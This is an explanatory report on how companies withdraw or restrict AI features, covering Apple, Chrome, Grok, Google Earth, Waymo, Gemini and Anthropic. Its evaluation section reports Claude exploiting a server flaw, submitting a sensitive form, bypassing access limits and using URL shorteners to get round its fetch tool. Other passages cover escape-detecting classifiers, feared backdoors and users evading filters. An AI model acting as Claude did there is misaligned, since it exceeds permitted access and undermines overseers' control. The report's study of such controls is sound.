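Deciding earlier would have saved Apple much more time than a flag. The company took 33 days from 14 December to announce the pause, and another 11 to release the update. It may also have had trouble judging how common the errors were, because the summaries were generated on people's phones. Users could report a bad summary, but Apple didn't disclose how many did.

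Apple paused the summaries for whole categories of apps. A writer at 9to5Mac found that the pause also affected Disney+, YouTube, Podcasts and the music-recognition app Shazam, where a misleading summary would probably do less harm. The phone's settings labelled each affected app "Temporarily Unavailable".

The news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, nearly six months after the public update removed them. Users could choose separately whether to have summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Anyone who chose news summaries saw a warning in red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

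Apple said it had improved the summaries, but heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described some as still strange. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had wanted the feature to stay off until there was no risk of a false headline. Apple's warning was an admission that some risk remained.

### What app stores can stop

Most app developers distribute updates through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Both stores let a developer release an update gradually and stop partway, but stopping doesn't remove the update from phones that already have it.

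Apple's *Release a version update in phases* sets out a seven-day schedule for sending an update to phones with automatic updates. The share receiving it rises each day, from 1% to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The developer can pause the schedule any number of times, for up to 30 days in total. Anyone can still download the update manually, even on the first day. If 10 million phones have automatic updates and the developer pauses on day four, up to a million may already have the new version, not counting manual downloads.

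Apple also lets developers take a faulty version out of the store. Under Apple's *Make a version unavailable for download*, a developer whose current version has a legal or usability problem must submit an update, or remove the app from the store if that isn't possible. Removal doesn't stop existing copies from working, according to an answer in the developer forum thread *What is the difference between "Remove from Sale" and "Delete App"*. A pause is milder, so it presumably leaves those copies working too.

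Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* says that after a halt, no more users receive the new version, but those who already have it keep it. If a developer halts an update at 5% of 10 million users, up to 500,000 people could be left with the faulty version until the developer releases a replacement.

Google Play also lets developers halt an update that has reached 100% of users. As Google's *Halting a fully rolled-out release* explains, the store then offers the previous version to new users and to anyone who hasn't yet installed the faulty one. Google warns that halting may achieve little once most people have updated. It also can't help with an app's first release, because there is no earlier version to offer.

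To remove a faulty version from people's phones, the developer has to release a newer one. Android Developers Blog (2018) suggests either fixing the fault or rebuilding the earlier version with a higher version code, the number that shows which version is newer. Google Play then treats the rebuilt app as an update, so rolling back still requires another installation on each user's phone.

A developer can also urge people to update. Google's *Prompt users to update to your latest app version* describes a tool that shows users of a chosen version a full-screen message the next time they open the app. They can dismiss it, but it comes back each time the app restarts from scratch. This should reach people who have neglected to update, but it doesn't force anyone to do so, and a newer version must already exist.

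If the app's AI function runs on a server or has a remote flag, the developer can turn the function off without waiting for any of this, then release the corrected version at a safer pace.

### Removing the AI model in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser can run a small AI model, Gemini Nano, on a user's computer. Websites can use it for tasks such as summarising and proofreading. Chrome normally downloads the model the first time a website or browser feature needs it, and chooses a version with about 2 billion or 4 billion parameters depending on the computer.

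An organisation that manages its employees' browsers can remove the model remotely. Its administrators set the policy GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings to 1, which prevents the download, according to the policy text on STIG Viewer (2025), a site that reproduces security guidelines. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that if a computer already has the model, Chrome deletes it when the policy disables the feature. This can happen during a session, even while the model is answering a request.

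Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* describes a central console that lets administrators enforce policies without visiting each computer. The policies apply to an enrolled browser when someone opens it, or to a managed account when its owner signs in. Microsoft Edge has a policy with the same name, and Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* confirms that this policy deletes an existing copy of the model and blocks new downloads.

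People who manage their own browsers have had fewer options. Google began giving them a setting to turn off and remove the model, but Android Authority (2026) reported in May that not everyone had it yet. Removing the model also doesn't turn off all of Chrome's AI. The tutorial *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* notes that some features don't use the on-device model and may still work.

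Chrome also deletes the model automatically if the computer runs low on disk space, or if the user goes 30 days without meeting certain conditions, which may include using the model. But Chrome can download the model again as soon as a website requests it, so a lasting withdrawal also needs a rule against downloading.

Google's account of model management doesn't mention a switch that would let Google itself turn the model off in browsers that no organisation manages, though Google may have one. It does describe a way to replace the model without a new version of Chrome. The browser checks for a new model when it starts, downloads it in the background and then uses it for all new requests. Google could use this to distribute a corrected model, although someone who leaves the browser open for weeks might not get it until they restart it.

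Each update requires downloading the whole model, so people with slow connections may keep the old model longer. Some functions, such as proofreading, also use a small set of additional weights that adapts the model to one task. Chrome checks for new versions of these weights every day, so Google may be able to correct a fault in proofreading sooner than one in the main model.

### Whether a remote flag is as good as a server

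Supporters of remote flags can argue that these flags make an on-device feature as easy to control as a server-side one. Guo and colleagues come close to this when they write that a developer can "instantly" disable a faulty feature without any action by users. Meta's experience makes this a reasonable argument. Meta can target an emergency push at one country or phone model and force the app to restart within seconds. It also compares samples of the settings on phones with those on its servers to measure how many phones have the new value. It regularly uses emergency pushes in drills that turn off less important features to reduce the load on its data centres, so engineers have used the mechanism before they need it in a crisis.

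This is probably good enough for most faults. If the summariser sometimes writes clumsy sentences, it hardly matters that a few phones keep it until the next day. A flag is also much faster than an app update, which can take months to reach the slowest tenth of users.

But the change is closer to instant on Meta's servers than on people's phones. In the experiment, 74% of reads still returned the old value after four hours of ordinary fetching. A forced restart is much faster, but it interrupts people, who may be writing a message, and Meta saves it for severe errors. The push system can also go wrong, as Meta's did in 2021.

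Unlike server-side switches, remote flags also work only if the phone receives the new setting and the app applies it. A phone in aeroplane mode can go on running an on-device model with the last settings it downloaded. A determined user may be able to block the app's connection to the settings server, or alter the app so that it ignores the flag. Neither workaround helps when the model runs on a server, because the phone can't produce a summary by itself. Control is weaker still over a downloadable model such as Muse Glimmer, which people can run in software that has no flag.

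The company can narrow the gap by making permission expire. Suppose the summariser's app has to renew its permission every 24 hours and turns the feature off if it can't. If the company stops renewing permissions, every unmodified copy will stop within a day, including those on phones that are offline. The app has to check the expiry time before each summary and not only at startup, since a session can last for days. It also has to guard against users who set the phone's clock back.

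MobileConfig has a weaker version of this. Developers can set a maximum age for the saved settings, and an app that starts with older settings waits to fetch new ones. With a limit of 48 hours, someone who starts the app every day would never notice a delay. By default, Meta's apps have no limit, because the company prefers fast startup and relies on emergency pushes for serious errors.

Permissions that expire sooner give the company tighter control but put more load on its servers. For 100 million phones, daily renewal means about 1,200 requests per second on average, while hourly renewal means about 28,000. If the app has to get permission for every summary, the company has almost as much control as it would with a server-side model, at least over unmodified copies of the app, but the summariser no longer works offline.

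Whether an expiring permission is worthwhile depends on why the model runs on the phone. If the reason is privacy, a permission check is only a small drawback, because the app can check whether the feature is allowed without sending the document. If people need the feature where there's no signal, as with a translation app for travellers, a permission that expires quickly could do more harm than the faults it guards against. A limit of a week or two might be better there, even though a withdrawn feature would keep working for longer on some phones.

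## Which parts of an AI product can be switched off separately

A company that can deliver a new setting quickly still has to decide how much the setting should turn off. In January 2026, for example, X and xAI restricted Grok's image features by subscription, country and the kind of image requested, while the chatbot kept answering other questions. Providers can divide a product in at least seven ways, and they often combine several.

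Some switches have an exact effect. For example, if the provider's software refuses every call to an image editor, nobody can use the editor. Statistical filters are less precise, so a classifier that blocks requests for sexual images will miss some of them and block some harmless requests by mistake. An exact switch lets the operator know what will stop, but it often removes more than the operator wanted.

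### Seven ways to divide a product

| What the provider cuts | Component that enforces the cut | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Function or tool | The code that lists tools for the model and runs its tool calls | Exact |
| Type of input or output | The code that accepts uploads and sends results | Exact for file types, but not for what the files show |
| Model version | The software that picks a model for each request | Exact |
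| User group | The account system | Exact for a subscription or an account, often uncertain for age |
| Country | A location check, usually based on the internet address | Mostly right, but users can disguise their location |
| Surface (app, website or programming interface) | The servers' check on which product sent the request | Exact if each product has its own credentials |
| Category of request | A classifier, or the model's training and instructions | Statistical |

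To withdraw a tool, the provider should both remove it from the model's list of available tools and refuse to run it. Removing it is usually enough, but a model that used the tool earlier in a conversation may call it again, and the call will work if the code that runs tools still accepts it.

A provider can also restrict a tool without removing it. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, tested how Claude Code reads web pages. Before fetching a page, Claude Code checks the site's name against Anthropic's blocklist. In September 2026 it refused to fetch pages from Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge, without contacting those sites. Claude Code sends Anthropic only the site's name, so this check can't block one article without blocking the whole newspaper.

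Switching off features by file type is easy because software can tell an image file from a text file, but it's a poor way to control content. A model that can't produce image files may still be able to write SVG, a text format that browsers display as a drawing.

Withdrawing a model version can also disable other functions. If the replacement can't read photographs, every function that depends on reading them stops working.

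A company can switch off a feature for one group of users only as accurately as its records identify that group. Billing records reliably show who has a paid plan. Blocking a single account is also exact, though its owner may open another. Age is harder to establish, because users can enter a false date of birth, and software that estimates age from behaviour will misclassify some adults as children and vice versa.

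Country rules have a similar weakness. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a machine elsewhere, can make someone in London appear to be in New York. Billing addresses and phone numbers are further evidence, but they often show where a person lives rather than where they are now. The company has to decide whether the rule should depend on a user's home country or current location.

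A company can switch off its app, website or API separately only if its servers can identify which one sent each request. Separate credentials for each are more reliable than a label such as "mobile app", which any programmer can copy.

An AI product can block a narrow category of requests, but not always accurately. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the launch statement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*, Anthropic promised that the model would refuse questions only on "a very narrow set of topics". A student's question about how a toxin works may still fall close to the boundary of those topics, and the safeguards will sometimes classify such questions wrongly.

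Classifiers can check actions as well as requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This restricts the product much less than removing the tool, since other calls to the same tool still run, but it doesn't block attempts the classifier fails to recognise.

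### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a picture editor gets a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask it to undress a real person in a photograph. The company has a filter that catches 95% of these requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It could also set a stricter threshold, which catches 99% but wrongly blocks 5%, or turn the editor off. These figures are invented, but they show how the mistakes add up:

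| Measure | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed (false negatives) | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, normal threshold | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Filter, strict threshold | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| Editor turned off | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 0 |

At the normal threshold, the filter classifies about 99% of requests correctly. But only 950 of the 10,940 requests it blocks, or about 9%, are harmful, because harmless requests are 999 times as common as harmful ones.

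The strict threshold stops 40 more harmful pictures a day but also blocks 39,960 more harmless requests, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful picture. Many people would accept blocking that many harmless requests to stop sexual images of children, but few would accept it to keep swear words out of birthday cards.

The company can reduce the false positives by combining cuts. If only 200,000 of the million requests include a photograph of a person and the company filters only those, the normal threshold would block 1,990 harmless requests instead of 9,990, assuming the same error rates. But the software that looks for people in photographs also makes mistakes, and any harmful request it misses would skip the filter.

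A filter is even less reliable against persistent users. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried five different wordings would have about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may do better. A provider can also suspend accounts that collect many refusals, which blocks all their requests instead of only those the filter catches. It would have to set the limit carefully, because harmless users whose requests resemble forbidden ones will also collect refusals.

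### Google Earth's image generator

Google tried a filter first when it added an image generator to Google Earth, its satellite map, on 30 July 2026. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type a description, and Google's Nano Banana 2 model produced an altered satellite view. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, Google suggested using the generator for property plans or to show Pompeii before the eruption.

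Journalists and researchers who use satellite pictures to check news reports objected at once. Google responded that it marked every image with a hidden watermark and prevented "image creation on harmful topics", according to an NPR passage quoted by the blog FlowingData. It withdrew the function a day after the launch. Google said it had seen professionals doing useful work with the tool, but also screenshots that appeared to break its rules, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

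A topic filter was probably the wrong tool for this problem. The request for a fake satellite picture of a flooded town may be identical whether the picture will illustrate a planning report or accompany a false news story. The harm depends on what someone later claims the picture shows, which a filter can't detect from the request. Turning off the function removed only the capability at issue, but professionals who had a good use for it lost it too.

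Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google also pointed out that the generated images never appeared to others in the main Google Earth view. That protected people looking at the map itself, but the screenshots were circulating elsewhere.

The company described the step as "rolling back" the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards. It suspended only that function, and the rest of Google Earth stayed available. In October, Google added another AI function to the product, an experimental map of temperature and rainfall for the next 15 days.

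The image model, Nano Banana 2, also continued to exist after the withdrawal. Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, describes it as part of Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them. Someone who wanted to fake a satellite picture could presumably upload a screenshot of the map to another image editor, but the result would no longer come from a product that people trust as a record of the world. Google gave that trust as a reason for the withdrawal.

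### Grok's image editing in January 2026

X and xAI restricted Grok's image functions in at least two steps. Users had been asking the chatbot to edit photos of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Researchers found it was producing thousands of such images an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*.

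By 9 January, only paying subscribers could make or edit pictures with Grok on X. The technology site TechSpot noted that anyone could still make them in the separate Grok app, which doesn't post its pictures publicly. On 14 January, X's safety team announced further measures. The German broadcaster DW and Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) both quote the announcement.

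| Restriction | Divided by | What it left reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers can create or edit images with Grok on X (by 9 January, restated on 14 January) | User group and surface | The same functions for subscribers; the separate Grok app, at least at first |
| The Grok account can't edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (14 January) | Category of request, for all users | Anything the block failed to recognise |
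| Users can't generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing where this is illegal (14 January) | Country and category of request | The same images in countries where they are legal |

The paywall was the most precise of these restrictions, since X knows who pays, but it was the least suited to the harm because subscribers could still make the same pictures. It may have deterred some users, as X holds subscribers' payment details and could identify them more easily. Lawmakers and victims called it "insulting" and "not effective", and they had a point, because it only limited who could make these pictures when the objection was that nobody should be able to.

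The ban on editing addressed the harm directly, but it depends on software that can detect real people and revealing clothing. At 3,000 attempts an hour, a block that missed 5% would let through 150 pictures an hour.

The third restriction was different for new pictures than for edited ones. X blocked users from editing photographs everywhere, but blocked them from generating new pictures only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". On that wording, a subscriber in a country with no such law could still ask for a new picture of a real person in a bikini. The restriction also covered only "the Grok account" and "Grok in X", and didn't mention the separate app. Someone in a blocked country could also try a VPN.

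The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that users could still edit images to undress people. The new setting may not have reached every server, the filter may have missed some requests, or the testers may have used a surface or wording that the block didn't cover. Someone looking at the finished picture can't tell which of these happened.

X could have turned off all image editing until it had a filter that worked. This would have stopped the harmful edits wherever X turned editing off, but also harmless ones, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph. That still seems a better first step than the paywall, given how many people the pictures were harming.

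### Waymo's driverless freeway rides

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, made a broad but precisely defined cut to its service in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

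ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day. The ban and the company's own pause covered different things:

| | California's ban | Waymo's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Freeways in California | Freeways in every market with freeway rides |
| What it stops | Driverless operation and driverless testing | Commercial rides |
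| What continues | City rides, and freeway driving outside California | City rides, and freeway tests with a trained specialist at the wheel |

Waymo paused its freeway rides but kept operating on city streets, according to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. These are five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 cities, perhaps because some areas contain more than one. California's ban legally affected only the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo said it extended the pause to the other three areas to evaluate the cars' performance.

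Withdrawing only construction zones, rather than every freeway, would have required the cars to recognise the zones or have an accurate list of them, and recognition had already failed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which a car failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into a planned construction zone. A list of planned closures might have kept the cars out, but only if it was complete and workers kept to the schedule.

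Digital maps, by contrast, show which roads are freeways, and this doesn't change quickly. Waymo hasn't explained how it implemented the pause, but setting the route-planning software to avoid freeways would be a simple and nearly exact way to do it. Journeys would be longer, but the company would avoid relying on the ability that was in doubt.

Suspending freeway rides doesn't fix how the software handles construction zones, which city streets also have, although cars usually travel more slowly there. Waymo had also paused freeway rides earlier in the year while it updated its software to handle construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It then resumed them, and the problem returned in November. This time, California will keep its restrictions until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, so the company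 can't end the suspension there by changing a setting.

### Internet access in Anthropic's evaluations

A company can also suspend a function for its own tests while customers keep it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
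- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used URL-shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the suspension covers all evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

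A company might cut a test machine's whole internet connection instead of just tightening a tool, because a rule that checks the addresses an agent requests can miss a page behind a shortened URL. Removing the page-fetching tool would close that route, but an agent that can run commands may still be able to download the page with an ordinary program. Neither method works without an internet connection.

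Blocking access to live web pages makes Anthropic's tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent that books travel or researches a company behaves differently without them. Testers can partly make up for this with saved pages or simulated tool results, like those in OpenAI's replays.

The suspension applied only to evaluations. Some of the actions that Anthropic described happened while its staff were using Claude for their work, and the suspension doesn't prevent those. It also doesn't stop customers from using Claude to search the web.

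### Other routes to the same result

People usually object to a result, and switching off one component may not prevent it, because an AI product can often produce the same result in several ways. Suppose the document editor from the earlier examples has a chat assistant that runs on the same model as the summariser. After the company turns off the "Summarise" button for everyone, users can still get an AI summary by pasting a document into the chat and asking for one.

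The company has three imperfect options. It can let users keep getting summaries through other features, which is reasonable if the fault was in the summary button's own code, such as sending the model the wrong document. It can use a classifier to block requests for summaries, but the classifier will miss some and may block a user who only wants a paragraph shortened. Or it can turn off the model, which also disables the chat assistant, translation and everything else that depends on it.

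A general-purpose model can do many tasks that nobody built as separate functions, so there may be no separate code to switch off. Traditional software has this problem less often, because each function usually has its own code. If an online shop turns off gift vouchers, customers can't get one by typing a request into the search box.

The leak matters less when the harmful part is outside the model, as it was with Instagram's withdrawn picture function. An assistant without access to a user's email account, for example, can still draft a message, but the user has to send it. Developers can make later withdrawals easier by putting powerful actions, such as payments or access to private data, in separate tools rather than in one tool that does everything.

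### One safety filter for every Gemini model

The parts of an AI product are also less separate than a list of switches suggests. On 27 February 2026, a single change disrupted seven of Google's Gemini models at once. The models belonged to three generations, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and businesses were using them through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI. Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) reproduces Google's incident report, which gives these times:

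| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:37 | Customers began getting errors |
| 04:54 | An automatic alert reached engineers |
| 06:00 | Most errors stopped for customers who had reserved capacity |
| 06:20 | Most errors stopped for customers who pay per request |
| 06:35 | Google confirmed that service was fully restored |

Someone had changed the configuration of a safety-filtering service that all Gemini models share, but not the models themselves. Certain requests then triggered a fault that disrupted the filter and reduced its capacity. Requests to the models depended on the filter, so they failed. Engineers reversed the configuration change and gave the filter more capacity.

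The fault spread to products as well as models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), the company's own preliminary notice, lists Dialogflow CX, which businesses use to build chatbots, Agent Assist, which helps call-centre staff, and the AI agent in Google's customer support. (The notice gives slightly different times, from 04:36 to 06:45.)

Switching from Gemini 2.5 to 2.0 that morning would not have helped, because both versions used the failing filter. Google listed the global endpoint, an address that isn't tied to one region, and several locations in the Americas as affected. A business may therefore have avoided the errors by sending its requests directly to a European region, if its rules on where data may go allowed this.

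The same coupling limits deliberate withdrawals. If all models share one filter setting, an operator who tightens it because of a problem in one product will also block more harmless requests in the others. Turning the filter off because it is causing errors removes that protection from every product. Per-product settings help, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the February disruption, since a fault in shared code can bring down the whole service even when only one product's setting has changed.

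Sharing a filter still has advantages. When engineers learn to recognise a new kind of misuse, they can protect every model with one change. With seven separate filters, they would have to update each one and might forget the oldest. Separate filters also need more machines, because each must have spare capacity for its own busiest hour.

A reasonable compromise is to share the filter's code but run separate copies in different regions and change them one at a time. Google's published promises are less specific. It says it will add mandatory checks to its rollouts and monitor critical dependencies more closely.

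### What outsiders cannot see

AI providers rarely publish a list of the functions they can switch off separately. Their safety documents mostly describe how models behave. For instance, the abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists tests of rule-breaking, computer use and alignment, among others, but not which functions Anthropic can switch off.

Outsiders therefore have to infer what controls exist from announcements and how products behave. The speed of Google Earth's withdrawal suggests that Google had a switch ready, but engineers could also have removed the button with a quick deployment. Announcements can also come late, as when Waymo confirmed to reporters on 17 November a pause that had taken effect on 11 November.

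Error messages can be misleading. During the Gemini disruption, customers who pay per request mainly received error 429, "Resource Exhausted", which normally suggests that a customer has sent too many requests or that the service is short of capacity. The message did not indicate that a safety filter was involved.

Saxton ran into the same difficulty from the user's side. Anthropic has a blocklist, some websites refuse Claude themselves, and others use security services that challenge any automated visitor. CNN's site returned an error to Claude but a normal page to an ordinary request, while Booking.com's page came back blank. A user who sees only that Claude couldn't read a page can't easily tell whether Anthropic, the website or a security company was responsible. Saxton could separate the causes only by sending comparison requests. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for the blocklist.

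Providers have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed list of filters and thresholds would help people find the gaps between them. But this doesn't justify hiding everything, since a provider could disclose that it can turn off image editing separately in each country and on each surface without revealing how its classifier recognises a forbidden picture. Regulators could then request a specific suspension, and would know in advance whether the provider had any intermediate option between an unreliable filter and a complete shutdown.

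## Who controls the switch when a model runs in someone else's product

When Meta withdrew its Instagram function, it owned the app, the servers and the model, but many AI features depend on several companies. A recruiter may use one company's document editor, which sends text to a second company's cloud, where a third company's model writes a summary. Each company controls different switches, and none sees the whole product.

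| Party | What it can turn off | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A customer's access, a model version, a tool it runs itself | Which button in the product sent a request, and what happens to the answer |
| Cloud host | A customer's account, or the machines that run the model | How the developer trained the model, and what each request is for |
| Application developer | Any function in its own product | How the developer trained the model, and why its answers change |
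| Company administrator | Features that have an administrator's setting, and access from the company's network | What employees do on their own devices |
| User | Features that have a user's setting | Which model produced an answer, and what the servers did with the text |

### Why the model's developer can't turn off one button

Suppose the company behind the document editor buys its model from an outside developer. The company sends every request for a summary, chat reply or translation under one API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to the developer's servers. Then the summary button starts attaching the wrong client's document.

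The model developer can revoke the editor's API key, and the next request will fail. But this stops chat and translation as well as summaries, because all three share the key. Only the editor's company can turn off summaries and leave the rest running, because the summary button and its feature flag are in the editor's code.

The developer could try to recognise summary requests by their system prompt and block those, but this is guesswork and fails once the customer rewords the prompt. Separate keys for each function would let the developer block summaries more precisely, though the customer decides which key each function uses. The developer has exact control only over parts that it runs itself, such as a web search tool on its servers.

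Revoking a key may not stop the feature. If the editor has a backup supplier, its software may send summary requests there within seconds. This is useful in an outage, but here the fault is in the editor's code, so the second model would receive the wrong documents too.

Retiring a model version affects every customer who uses it, so developers usually announce the retirement date weeks or months ahead. In an emergency, they would more likely put a stricter filter in front of the model than retire it.

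If a cloud host sells the model, the host normally issues the credentials and sends the bills. The model's developer may not know who the customer is, and may have to ask the host to cut off access. Withdrawal then takes longer because the host also has to make a decision.

### Fixed versions and private installations

Businesses often choose a fixed model version, with a dated name, instead of a name that always points to the latest version. The weights then stay the same, so the customer's test results remain useful, but the customer doesn't get corrections automatically. If the developer trains a new version that invents fewer contract clauses, a customer on the old version won't see that improvement until it switches.

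Using a fixed version keeps only the model unchanged. The host can still change the software around it, as Google did in February 2026, when a new safety-filter configuration disrupted seven Gemini models.

The supplier has less control when customers install the software on their own machines. *Feature Gates* (mgamea, 2025) sets out a plan for GitLab, whose software helps programmers store and release code. For the services that GitLab runs, a central service would send out settings, and an on-call engineer could use a kill switch. Installations that customers manage would instead use default settings packaged with each release.

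If GitLab shipped an AI function switched on in its monthly release and found a fault a week later, this plan would let it turn the function off on its own service that day. A customer's installation would keep running the function until the customer changed the setting or installed a corrected release.

A disconnected installation has no link to the supplier. The supplier could use an expiring licence, as it could for an on-device model, but the software might then stop during a crisis because nobody could deliver the renewal. A hospital or an army could reasonably refuse to buy it on those terms.

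### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, American courts considered whether a developer could disable a model it had already delivered. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The Claude Gov models are versions of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, supplied through partner companies.

The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage sensitive systems. Anthropic is the first American company to receive this label, according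 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The government set out its technical case in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic denied this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence it submitted:

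| The Pentagon's concern | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery |
| Claude could degrade as Anthropic adds new data | A delivered model doesn't change, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it |
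| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | Its usage policy is only a contract term, which it can't enforce technically, and it can't see the department's prompts |

Michael later explained the last concern by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department, at a meeting in December 2025, to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

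At a hearing in March, a government lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, but said an audit was under way. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

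Anthropic has more control over how its ordinary customers use Claude. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

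The evidence counts strongly against the claim that Anthropic could turn Claude off remotely, but less strongly against the concern about hidden behaviour. A developer shapes a model's responses in training, and no one can test every prompt, so a model could in principle refuse certain tasks without any outside signal. This is true of every supplier's model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage it.

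The lack of a switch is also a disadvantage for Anthropic. If the department broke the two restrictions, the company could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next version, but it couldn't stop the copy already in use and might never learn of the breach.

The legal outcome is unsettled. The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology fell within the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.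 A secretary could weigh those risks whether or not Anthropic had a switch. One judge dissented, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeal that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Agencies could also cut off access themselves. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access to Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks.

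Removing Claude from other software was slower. The Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to do it, and the health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. An administrator can block a chatbot with one network rule, but replacing a model inside other software requires first finding every program that calls it.

### Firefox's AI controls

Mozilla gave individual users a switch in version 148 of its Firefox browser, due for release on 24 February 2026. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the new settings panel covered five functions at launch:

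- translation of web pages
- descriptions of images in PDF files
- suggested groups and names for tabs
- key points from a linked page
- a chatbot in the sidebar

Users can block each AI feature separately or block them all with "Block AI enhancements". That switch also covers AI features Mozilla hasn't released yet, and the user's choice survives updates. This is unusual, and it means someone who wants no AI doesn't have to check the settings after every release. Users can still make exceptions, for example to keep translation.

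The switch works on the user's computer, so it takes effect without a new setting from Mozilla. If a blocked function uses an on-device model, Firefox deletes the downloaded copy.

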